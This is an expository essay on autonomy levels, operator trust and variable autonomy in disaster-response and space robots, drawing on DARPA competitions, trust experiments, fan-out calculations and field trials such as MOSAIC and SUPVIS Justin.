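Disaster robots may become more autonomous. In August 2026, the Japanese government and TEPCO were planning to form a group of companies and universities to discuss using AI-controlled robots at Fukushima, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026). The candidates include drones for surveying buildings and arms for cutting up pipes. TEPCO does not plan to retrieve debris from reactor 3 on a large scale until 2037, so there is time to test such robots on jobs where a mistake would do little harm.

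### Humanoid robots on a bad link

The accident at Fukushima prompted DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to hold a competition for disaster robots called the DARPA Robotics Challenge. The robots had to do jobs such as driving a car, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Their operators could not see them directly. DARPA held trials in December 2013 and the final in June 2015.

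It also deliberately limited communication between robots and operators. In the final, a robot indoors could always exchange 9,600 bits a second with its operators, slightly less than William Verplank had assumed for his submersible in the 1970s. Larger data, such as detailed pictures, arrived only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds between them.

Continuous steering from live video was therefore impractical indoors. On many teams, the operator fitted a 3D model of the valve over the robot's laser scan of it. The software then planned how to reach the valve, and the operator checked the plan before the robot moved. This is about level 5 on the 1978 scale, at which the computer carries out its recommendation if a person agrees. Operators also wanted the option of dropping to a lower level and moving one hand or one joint when a plan did not work.

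The method divides the work sensibly for a slow link. The operator recognises the valve, which is hard for the robot, and the robot does the part that needs quick feedback. The method also gives the operator a reason to study the scene, because the model will not fit if the operator has misunderstood the picture.

Holly Yanco, Adam Norton and colleagues watched eight of the 15 teams at the trials. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), by Norton, Yanco and colleagues, compared how 20 of the 23 teams in the final worked with how they performed. Teams tended to do better if they balanced what the operator did with what the robot could do, and if they combined data from several sensors in views the operator could look at from different angles. These are correlations, and a team with time to build a good interface probably also had time to get the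 rest of its system working well.

Even with more autonomy, many teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals needed several people to run one robot, though these people now checked scans and plans instead of moving joints. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, whose own team competed, counted operator errors among the important causes of failure. They thought that improving how people and robots work together would be the most cost-effective way to improve results.

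A robot that waits for approval can still fall over if the person approves the wrong plan. The teams also knew their systems far better than a rescue crew with 20 minutes of instruction would. Several used the ready-made Atlas robot from Boston Dynamics, but even they had written their own software and interfaces. A rescue crew would presumably make more errors with the same interface.

### One person and a team of robots

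DARPA's next competition of this kind, the Subterranean Challenge, reversed the ratio of people to robots. Each team sent several robots to search tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and for dummies that stood in for survivors. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could see the robots' data and give them commands during the run. To score a point, a team had to identify an object and report its location to within 5 metres.

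At the final in September 2021, in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, the teams CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. Rock blocked the radio signals, so the robots had to navigate and explore on their own whenever they went out of range. The supervisor could still send a robot to a promising passage when the link allowed, and had to decide which of the robots' possible finds to report.

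Members of the CSIRO team later tested how much the supervisor contributed. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search and Rescue Missions* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues compared robots with a human operator to robots working entirely alone. Robots with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety problems, although the two arrangements scored about the same under routine conditions. Operators mostly set priorities by marking places to search, and sometimes helped a robot through a difficult spot.

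The operators found the first object sooner than the fully autonomous system did, but took longer to respond to information from the robots. One would expect this delay when several robots report to one person, because the operator can't act on a message before reading it.

Controlling one robot took so much of the Miami operators' attention that they had little left for the search. Supervisors of several robots, like these, have more time for the search as a whole but know less about what each robot is doing. In either arrangement, people can fail to recognise a survivor on the screen.

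### How many robots can one person run?

Designers can make a rough estimate from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long its operator needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), call the number of robots that one person can run "fan-out":

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

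Suppose a search robot can explore for 120 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of help. While it explores, the operator can help four other robots for 30 seconds each before returning to the first. The fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1, or five robots.

Most people could not manage this, because the operator has no spare time in the cycle and has to understand each robot's situation as soon as its picture appears. After looking at four other robots, an operator needs time to work out where this one is and what it was doing. The operators in Miami needed that time even with only one robot. The table adds 20 seconds for this, an invented figure, and also shows what happens if rough ground halves the neglect time.

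| Situation | Calculation | Robots (whole number) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| 20 seconds to work out each robot's situation | 120 / 50 + 1 = 3.4 | 3 |
| Rough ground | 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Both | 60 / 50 + 1 = 2.2 | 2 |

The formula also assumes that the robots need help one after another, at regular intervals. Real robots get stuck at irregular times, sometimes two at once. If both times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 120 and 30 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives a much worse result for five robots. On average, one robot is idle in the queue at any moment, and a robot that needs help waits about 37 seconds before the operator turns to it. The operator is still free for a fifth of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

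The formula never gives less than one robot per person. It gives exactly one when a robot's neglect time is zero, as it may be in dense rubble, but the rescue studies suggest that such a robot needs two people. The formula counts the time needed to keep a robot moving but not the time needed to look at what it has found.

Designers therefore have to measure both times with the real crew, on terrain like the mission's, while the crew does its other work. They need to know how long each robot can safely wait. If the average wait is 37 seconds, a robot that will slide into a hole 20 seconds after it signals for help needs the authority to back away by itself.

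## Does a more autonomous robot get the trust it deserves?

A supervisor of several robots can watch only one at a time, leaving the others unattended. How long the supervisor leaves a robot unattended depends partly on trust, and people can trust a robot far more or far less than its record justifies.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the operator's willingness to depend on the robot because they expect it to behave in a certain way. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot drive. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the assurance that a system will behave as expected.

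Operators can rely on a robot they do not trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that people with a very high workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they distrust it. Operators may also steer a robot they trust, perhaps because of a mission rule. A record of who was steering is therefore a poor measure of trust. Questionnaires measure trust better, but Marble (2020) warns that much research has confused trust with perceived reliability, and that workload and situation awareness also affect people's answers.

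Hobbs and colleagues use a definition of trustworthiness that takes into account how much authority a robot has and what its actions could lead to. By that definition, a submersible that is good at finding leaks becomes less trustworthy when its owner also lets it close valves, although nothing inside it has changed. A more autonomous robot therefore has to be more competent to deserve the same trust.

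People can also approve of using robots they consider unreliable. In a German population survey, respondents could pick up to five areas where robots should have priority, and space, the deep sea and rescue ranked high. But only a quarter to a third considered robots and AI reliable and free of errors, according to Straube and colleagues. That is a strict standard, since hardly any machine is free of errors. Respondents probably favoured using robots in these places because it keeps people out of danger, and perhaps also because the seabed is far from anyone's daily life.

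### Missed failures and needless work

Suppose a submersible's software judges 100 photographs of valves and gets five wrong. A pilot can check each photograph in a minute and always spots an error. A pilot who trusts the software completely checks nothing and misses all five errors, while one who doesn't trust it at all spends 100 minutes checking every photograph, so the software saves no work.

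A third pilot knows that the software is less reliable in cloudy water and checks the 20 cloudy photographs. Four of the five errors are among them, so this pilot misses only one. All three pilots may know that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, but they can't work out from that figure which photographs to check.

Distrust can also keep people from using a good system. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought that pilots would probably switch off an automated system after it made a single mistake, losing whatever protection it gave them. The trust limit in NASA's 2003 method for choosing autonomy levels is also an attitude, so it can be too high or too low.

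### Driving a robot that starts to fail

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people drove a real robot through a slalom course, passing each gate on a particular side. They could switch between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot helped prevent collisions. Other tasks kept them so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time.

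The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way sometimes. It became less reliable early in some runs, and in the middle or near the end of others. After each wrong turn, participants heard how many there had been so far and what the penalty would be.

These drops in reliability affected how much participants trusted the robot, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. Their trust was also more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a bad sign for calibrated trust, because an operator who performs poorly may distrust a robot that has worked well.

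In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed the same data to see whether a robot could detect a loss of trust from its operator's behaviour. They counted how many switches followed a warning about a wrong turn.

| When reliability dropped | All mode switches | Switches after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| Middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
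| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Participants switched most often when the drop came in the middle of a run. But only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning, so a robot could not reliably infer lost trust from a switch alone.

The findings on speed are hard to reconcile. Participants took twice as long to switch away from autonomy when the drop came in the middle as when it came early. Kaniarasu and colleagues also conclude that people were slower to recognise an early drop, but they base this on the few switches that followed a warning.

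Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up trusted the robot less but used its autonomous mode more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a robot keeps failing, people cannot tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler possible explanation is that if the robot made its deliberate mistakes in the autonomous mode, people who used that mode more would have heard more warnings.

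### Trust during the run and afterwards

Researchers usually ask about trust after a run. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) also asked during the run. They found that the questionnaires at the end did not show that early robot failures had lowered people's trust.

In an invented example, two operators each supervise a robot for 12 minutes, starting with a trust of 8 out of 10. A failure cuts an operator's trust to 4, and it then recovers by half a point a minute until it is back to 8.

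| When the robot fails | Trust at the end | Average trust during the run |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | 8 | 6.7 |
| After 10 minutes | 5 | 7.4 |

The operator who saw the early failure distrusted the robot for eight minutes, and may have spent that time steering a robot that was working properly. Yet a questionnaire given at the end would suggest that the late failure did more harm.

Desai and colleagues also found that operators' trust lags behind changes in the robot's reliability. An operator may keep trusting a robot for a while after it starts to fail, and keep distrusting it after it has recovered.

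Some participants could see how confident the robot was. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that this feedback helped them choose the better mode but increased their workload and did not change their trust. The comparison is weak because the 12 people without the feedback averaged 37 years old and the 16 with it averaged 22. According to the project's own summary on Grantome, however, feedback on the robot's status can improve trust.

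A more worrying finding in the same summary is that operators trusted the robot more when researchers reduced their situation awareness. Some experiments suggest that greater autonomy leaves operators less aware of what is happening. If so, it may also make them trust the robot more without making it more reliable, because they see fewer of its mistakes.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. A robot labelled as an emergency guide first led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one.

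While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Participants could instead leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 it had just led the wrong way.

In one later variation, the robot pointed six participants towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed beside the robot until someone fetched them, and only two left the way they had come in.

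These results surprised the researchers because people in their earlier computer simulations had often abandoned a robot that guided them badly. In a later review, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) write that their experiments partly support their theory of trust and partly conflict with it.

The staged fire measured reliance, and since everybody followed the robot, the result can't show whether its earlier mistakes had reduced their trust. Some of the 13 people may have had doubts but followed because the smoke left them little time to think. They may also have reasoned that a robot can be bad at finding a meeting room and still know where the exits are. The group was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18.

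### Do trained operators behave like this?

People can follow a robot's bad advice even when there is no emergency. *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 12 people drove a small robot through a maze marked on the floor while it showed them which way to go. An experimenter secretly chose the directions. The maze was easy to solve without help, but after one run with good advice, all but one of the participants who then got bad advice followed it into a dead end. Trust ratings fell after the bad runs and recovered after a good one, although with so few people the fall was not statistically significant.

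Unlike these participants, trained operators know their machine. Louca and colleagues interviewed 13 experts who use remote-controlled arms for nuclear work, underwater work, bomb disposal or surgery. For every group except the surgeons, trust depended most on a thorough engineering understanding of what the system could and could not do. The experts welcomed technical aids but considered them less important.

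The nuclear operators trusted their robot arms with some movements and not others. One was "happy in instances where the kit is in control", such as when an arm followed a programmed path through open space, but wanted full control for the actual task. When the arm fitted a nut, for example, the operator had to feel whether the nut had gone on crooked. Another trusted the programmed movements partly because a second person had checked each one.

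Calibrated trust should look like this, with a separate judgement for each function. But the interviews were about robots with little autonomy, and experts who describe their trust sensibly may still miss a failure after months without one. The fire and maze studies can't show how likely that is on a long mission.

The bystander experiments probably apply best to people who get little preparation, like the rescue crews in Miami, and they apply even more directly to survivors. If a robot finds someone in a damaged building and points to an exit, the person will know nothing about its record and may well follow it, so its designers should not count on survivors to notice a bad route.

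### Earning trust through tests

Hobbs and colleagues, from NASA, the US Air Force and other organisations involved in space, propose that engineers track trust while developing a system by giving it two scores from 1 to 9. One describes how mature the autonomy is, from an idea to software that has worked on several missions. The other describes who has accepted the autonomy and under what conditions.

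| Trust level | Who finds the system's performance acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|
| 1 | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | A tester finds it acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | So does a tester under varied conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | So does an operator in a simulation |
| 6 | So does an operator in a relevant environment |
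| 7 | So does an operator in the real working environment |
| 8 | So does an operator under varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | So does the whole community of operators under such conditions |

People are overconfident in a system when their trust is ahead of its maturity, and they may leave a good system unused when their trust is behind. Operators have to see the system fail, or nearly fail, before it can reach the top two levels of the scale. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the scale, because an operator who has only seen the system work well does not know where to look for trouble.

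Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scale with a spacecraft that learns to dock with another. In an early flight test, two real spacecraft could stay 50 kilometres apart while their software treated the distance as one kilometre. Later, the docking spacecraft would plan each phase of the approach and request approval before carrying it out. Once it had docked, operators would move it away and have it try again from another angle or in different light.

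NASA gradually introduced AEGIS, software that lets a rover choose rocks to study. The team uploaded it to Opportunity in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for nearly six years and losing it would have mattered less. They let the software plan more and more steps of an observation before allowing it to carry out an observation. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since 2016, and Perseverance has had it for its main mission.

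The scale does not specify how many tests are enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a docking system fails less than once in 100 attempts, operators need at least 299 attempts without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Most of those attempts would have to be simulations. Without a fixed number, operators are likely to make up their minds too soon. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

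Acceptance is also an attitude, even when a whole community shares it. A system that every operator accepts might be excellent, or its operators might all have stopped questioning it. The trust score therefore has to be read alongside separate evidence of how often the system fails. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, an earlier paper from the same partnership of US space agencies (by Jones, Stafford and colleagues), recommends better recording and sharing of problems in space operations, which would give operators some of that evidence.

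### Enough trust for the task

Much of the research on trust in robots looks at how to restore it after a failure, and the results are mixed. Webb and Hunt (2026) summarize this research in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. They report that apologies work better soon after a mistake, explanations work less well after a serious one, and no method has proved best.

Webb and Hunt propose that teams aim for enough trust for the task, which they call "trust satisficing", from a term for settling on something good enough. The amount required changes during a mission. A fire crew may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building, but that level of trust may be too low once the robot finds an injured person, even though it has made no mistake.

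When trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, give the task to someone else, or give the robot less autonomy so that less trust is needed. When trust is too high, the team can lower it with timely warnings about the robot's limits. Webb and Hunt want robots to help by estimating how much people trust them, using signs such as how often operators intervene or how closely a person and a robot move together.

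In one experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. The researchers deliberately interrupted communication during some runs. One participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Some participants said a robot that stayed nearby became part of the team.

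Using such findings to raise trust is risky, because a robot that stays close and moves in step with its operator may seem more trustworthy without being any better at finding gas. If people trust a robot that isn't reliable enough for the task, the team will work together smoothly until the robot fails. A team therefore needs to check both whether people trust the robot enough for the task and whether it is reliable enough.

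For deciding how much autonomy to allow, Webb and Hunt combine trust with moral stakes. They give examples for two of the four combinations.

| | Low moral stakes | High moral stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Full autonomy may be acceptable, as for a slow rover mapping an empty building | No example, but a person should settle moral dilemmas |
| **Low trust** | No example | Less autonomy, as for an unreliable drone flying near civilians |

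The rule is sensible for the drone, whose operator can take over or land it. When trust and stakes are both low, a team might reasonably let the robot try, since a failure would do little harm and the operators would learn something about its limits.

### When nobody can take over

The rule is harder to apply to a landing on Mars, which can be over before its first signal reaches Earth. Suppose a cargo lander must land near a base where astronauts live, and its controllers on Earth do not trust it to avoid the base. Trust is low and the moral stakes are high, so the rule calls for less autonomy. But if the controllers take away the lander's authority to steer, nobody will steer it, which is probably more dangerous.

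The controllers can still act on the rule before launch. They could choose a landing site far enough from the base that the lander would miss it even with the worst likely error. This lowers the stakes without changing the lander's autonomy. They could also give the astronauts a command to divert the lander, if the astronauts would have time to use it and the lander would have somewhere safe to go. If neither option is possible and more tests do not justify more trust, the lander should not fly.

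Engineers had to earn trust in Perseverance's navigation system before the rover landed on Mars in 2021. The system compared the ground below with a map and steered the rover away from hazards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers first tried it on pictures from earlier landings and data from a rocket flight, then on helicopters, and then on a rocket that could take off and land vertically. On Mars it brought the rover down within 5 metres of its target. Engineers could not have rehearsed the whole landing on Mars, and no lives were at risk if it failed.

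A loss of trust during a mission can cause the same problem. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot might hand back control by itself when trust falls too low. If the robot in the rubble did this with its radio link down and water rising, nobody would be in control. It should give up control only if a person confirms in time that they have taken over, and otherwise follow a plan that people have already approved.

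That plan may have to settle a moral question. If the robot has found a survivor and carries the only light and microphone, the rescue team may want it to stay, even if the water will destroy it. People can decide this before the robot goes in, while they have time to discuss it.

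## Can the level change during a mission without confusing the operator?

Variable autonomy is the engineering term for letting a robot's level of autonomy change during a mission, as when the robot hands control back to a person. A submersible can follow a pipeline by itself in open water, and its pilot can steer it through a tangle of fishing nets, so the designers do not have to find one level that suits both. But the pilot has to keep track of whether the robot or the pilot is steering.

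### Who may change the level

In the simplest arrangement, which Chiou and colleagues call human initiative, only the operator can change the level of autonomy, usually by pressing a button. Operators should know the current level because they chose it. But they have to notice when a change is needed, and they need a working link to the robot to order it.

Under robot initiative, only the robot's software can change the level. The operator does not have to decide when to change it, but cannot take the controls even after seeing a net that the robot has missed. Under mixed initiative, either can change the level. The software can do so when the operator is busy, and the operator can do so when the software is wrong, but each can also undo a change the other has just made.

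Changing the level of autonomy is itself a function, so it can have its own level on the 1978 scale. A robot can recommend that the pilot take over (level 4), hand over control unless the pilot objects in time (level 6), or hand over control and then tell the pilot (level 7). A requirement that the robot "may change its level of autonomy", with no further detail, would allow all three.

### One switch, step by step

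Suppose the submersible is following the pipeline by itself while its pilot writes up notes, and the sonar picture becomes too noisy for the software to keep to the pipe. This triggers a switch in the level of autonomy. A fault, a lost link, slow progress or a loss of trust can also trigger one. Making the trigger less sensitive reduces needless switches but leaves the pilot less time to respond.

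The vehicle then has to alert the operator to the change. In the experiments by Chiou and colleagues, the software sounded an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, announced the new level in a synthetic voice, and displayed a message on the screen.

The next step is the transfer of authority, when the joystick starts to work. If the pilot is already pushing the stick forward, the vehicle will lurch. Operators of the early robot arm SUPERMAN had a similar problem with mismatched arm positions. It also arises with exoskeletons, which let operators guide a robot with their own arm movements, because their arms and the robot's have to line up before the robot can safely follow. In a field test in Utah, a person wearing an exoskeleton took over from a robot at difficult points.

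The pilot now has authority but may not yet know what is happening. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. The last step is to work out where the pipe is, how fast the vehicle is drifting and what the software was doing, which may well take longer than the other steps together. If the software needs 4 seconds to detect the trouble, and the pilot needs 3 seconds to take in the warning and another 15 to understand the scene, the vehicle has to operate safely without the pilot's help for 22 seconds. That is easy if it can hover, but if it is drifting towards a rock 10 seconds away, the pilot will understand the scene too late to help.

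A switch the other way, from pilot to robot, may be harder than it looks. The software has been receiving the sensor data all along, but the pilot may have changed the plan without entering the change.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the robot is in one mode but it is in another. For example, a pilot may let go of the stick and look away, thinking the submersible is holding its own depth, while it sinks. If the pilot wrongly thinks it is under manual control, they may push the stick, see no response and push harder.

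An operator can confuse two modes even when they have the same level of autonomy. At Fukushima, the operator S.H. used the same game controller to drive the robot and to move its arm. If he had forgotten which mode was active, he could have driven the robot off a step while trying to move the arm.

Operators can lose track because they missed a notice, or because one change caused another they did not expect. The European space standard guards against the second cause by forbidding a mode change from switching a disabled function back on.

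The number of possible modes also grows quickly with the number of functions. A submersible with four functions, each with three possible levels, has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Designers can instead offer the pilot three or four sensible combinations, though this reduces flexibility somewhat.

### Software that takes over from the driver

Chiou and colleagues built software that could switch a wheeled robot between remote control and self-driving. It compared the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal driver would reach on the way to the same goal, with no unexpected obstacles. The difference between the two is the error, e. Because a robot may slow down for a moment for good reasons, the software smoothed the error over time:

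Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁.

In the first version, the software switched whenever the smoothed error E passed 0.07 metres a second, whoever was driving. If the robot stood still, e was 0.1, and E took 20 updates to climb from zero to the threshold. If e was 0.08, it took 34. The researchers had chosen the threshold and the smoothing to match the moments when people had switched in an earlier experiment.

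This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic and added a rule to stop the software from switching while the robot was reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

In the first test of the new version, sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove a simulated robot through a maze-like course and back. In some places, artificial noise in the robot's laser scanner data made self-driving worse. In others, participants had to judge whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, which distracted them from driving. The same people had done the course seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch the level of autonomy.

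The second test used a real robot in a university building, with 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part before. They searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals, which represented victims (a meerkat for a living one, a teddy bear for a dead one), and marked what they found on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser's readings.

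| Average per run | Remote control only | Operator switches | Either switches | Software switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: driving time | – | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Simulation: workload score | – | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Simulation: number of switches | – | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: driving time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | – |
| Real robot: workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 | – |
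| Real robot: number of switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 | – |

In the simulation, participants drove faster and reported less workload when the software could change the autonomy level. They also solved the shape puzzles about as fast as when they had nothing else to do. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". But practice may explain much of the improvement, because everyone had already driven the course with operator-only switching. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four participants it made none.

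When the software alone decided when to switch, it completed the course with about three switches, so many of the operators' own switches were probably unnecessary. People who switched often in one test also switched often in the other, and how often they switched was unrelated to how well they drove. Some people seem to switch out of habit or because they like to be in control.

With the real robot, the advantage of mixed initiative disappeared. Participants were significantly faster with operator-only switching than with remote control. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. None of the arrangements clearly changed how well participants filled in the floor plan.

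Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict between the operator and the software over control. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get through the narrowed doorway. The software detected only that the robot was not heading efficiently for its goal, and switched to self-driving. The participants had not finished, so they switched back. Many said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times.

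The switch counts fit this account. On average, the software made 3.4 switches per run and the operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than they made when only they could switch. Operators would make about that many extra switches if they reversed three out of four of the software's, although averages cannot prove that they did. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, perhaps because the conflict wasted time, or because the software stepped in more often for people who were driving badly.

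The software already paused for a couple of seconds after each switch, but that was too short to prevent the conflict. Chiou and colleagues suggest that it try to predict what the operator intends, or negotiate before taking over. A simpler rule might cover many cases. The software could take over only if nobody has touched the joystick for several seconds, which would distinguish an operator who is busy elsewhere from one who is looking at a sign. If the operator is steering but stuck, the software could offer help and wait for an answer.

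### Summaries of the surroundings

Better information can also help an operator switch faster. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock disaster mission. Participants had five minutes to bring a robot along a route through an outdoor arena and find as many victims as they could. The robot could follow the route by itself, but one of the two victims was hidden off the route, so the participant had to take over to look for them. Participants also had to solve a continuous series of shape puzzles.

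Each participant did one run with an ordinary display and one with a display that also showed three scores between 0 and 1. The scores summarised radiation, noise in the laser scanner and signs of human activity. When a score rose, the system sounded a warning.

The method behind the scores appears in Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*. The score for human activity depends on which belongings the camera recognises and how scattered they are. A watch or a phone counts for more than a backpack, because people are more likely to have it on them. For radiation, the published settings give

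score = 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 8G)),

where G is the dose rate in microsieverts an hour. The score is about 0.01 at a rate of 0.4, exactly 0.5 at a rate of 1 and above 0.999 at a rate of 2. This makes a small rise easy to notice, but it hides the difference between 2 microsieverts an hour and the 40,000 that the robot Quince measured at Fukushima. Operators therefore still need the actual reading, which the experiment's display also showed.

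The results cover 14 people. When they had the scores, they switched autonomy levels significantly faster when the situation changed, reported less workload and were more confident in their understanding of the situation. They did not find significantly more victims, solve the puzzles better or complete the route more often.

These findings are promising but tentative. The researchers compared 12 measures and, because the study was exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the scores had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The warning sound may also explain part of the faster switching, since it presumably came only with the scores. Participants had learned in training to take over when the situation changed. Some waited for the three-second warning to finish before taking over, which suggests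 that a long alarm can delay the operator's response.

The findings on trust are harder to interpret because the study's summary doesn't match its detailed results. According to the summary, the scores encouraged participants with higher trust in the system to use remote control more. In the detailed results, participants with low trust strongly favoured self-driving without the scores and remote control with them, while those with high trust used the two modes about equally in both cases. Higher trust therefore went with more remote control only when the scores were absent.

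People with low trust may have left the driving to the robot because they felt too unsure of the surroundings to drive themselves, and the scores may have given them the confidence to take over. But a pattern among 14 people is weak evidence, and the researchers had excluded a participant who had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used self-driving. Designers should not assume that an operator who takes the controls distrusts the robot.

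### Changing the level for a team of robots

An operator of several robots may need to change the team's plan, redirect one robot or steer it by hand. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a separate level of autonomy for each of these tasks.

| Level | What the robots do | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Choose objectives from a shared map and agree on who does what | Add, remove or prioritise objectives for the team |
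| Task | One robot works out and carries out the steps for an objective | Send that robot somewhere else or disable some of its actions |
| Driver | One robot follows direct commands, perhaps with help to avoid obstacles | Steer the robot or move its arm |

The robots normally work at the mission level, and the operator moves to a lower level only when something goes wrong or needs precision. When one robot is at the driver level, the others can still choose their own objectives.

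The team tested MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. They planned for three scouts to explore and two robots with scientific instruments to follow them. Water damage disabled one scout before the final 40-minute run, so four robots took part. That scout was the only one that could detect interesting rocks by itself, so the operator had to mark them by hand.

The robots completed 14 of 17 measurements, and the researchers report an "autonomy ratio" of 86 per cent. They calculated it as

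autonomy ratio = N / (N + I),

where N is the time robots spent working or planning by themselves and I is the time the operator spent steering or troubleshooting them. Yet the operator was busy for 78.2 per cent of the run: 31.4 per cent steering, 19.5 per cent troubleshooting and 27.3 per cent actively monitoring.

Both figures can be right because one person controlled all four robots. Each robot needed manual control for an average of 8.45 per cent of the run, which adds up to 33.8 per cent for the four, close to the share of time the operator spent steering. The ratio also leaves out monitoring and treats planning as autonomous work, although the researchers count planning as lost time in their separate measure of downtime. An owner deciding how many operators to hire should look at the operator's time, not the autonomy ratio.

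One scout needed almost no manual work, while another, Spot, needed it for 17 per cent of the run after a software and network problem stopped its autonomous program. A robot with an instrument on its arm needed it for 12.4 per cent, mostly for fine positioning before measurements.

The run also showed how mode confusion can start. The wheeled robot Husky was taking measurements, but its software failed to register this and recorded its state as "planning" for about 81 per cent of the time. An operator who relied on that label might have thought Husky was idle and interrupted its measurements to find out why.

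Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a second operator who only steers, because while a lone operator is guiding an arm precisely, nobody is watching for more urgent trouble. Their own operator already had help from geologists, who chose the exact points to measure. The team hopes eventually to run about ten robots with two or three operators, a more believable goal than running ten with one.

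### Astronauts who choose the level

Space agencies have tried several levels of autonomy with astronauts on the International Space Station and robots on Earth. At first, each experiment mostly tested one way of commanding a robot. In 2009 an astronaut sent files of commands to a Canadian rover and could not then interrupt them. In 2013 three astronauts supervised NASA's K10 rover and could step in with individual commands. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics*, a 2017 paper on that work, reports that all of their interventions succeeded. They had only an hour of training before each session, but a 3D view showed them what the rover was doing.

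The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a similar approach in SUPVIS Justin, in which astronauts looked after a simulated Martian solar farm through the humanoid robot Rollin' Justin. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, 2019) describes sessions with three astronauts in August 2017 and one in March 2018. On a tablet, the astronaut tapped an object in the robot's camera picture, such as a solar panel, and chose from a short list of commands, and the robot worked out the movements. Mission control could remove irrelevant commands from the list.

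All four astronauts completed their tasks, some of which they had not practised. They could put the tablet aside for another job and quickly pick up the robot's work again. The display always showed the current goals, which probably helped. It also offered only one level of autonomy, so they did not have to remember which level was active.

Even so, all four asked for more levels. They wanted to give the robot bigger jobs in a single command, and to move its hand directly when it could not solve a problem. This is good evidence that operators want flexibility, though people often ask for options before they have had to manage them.

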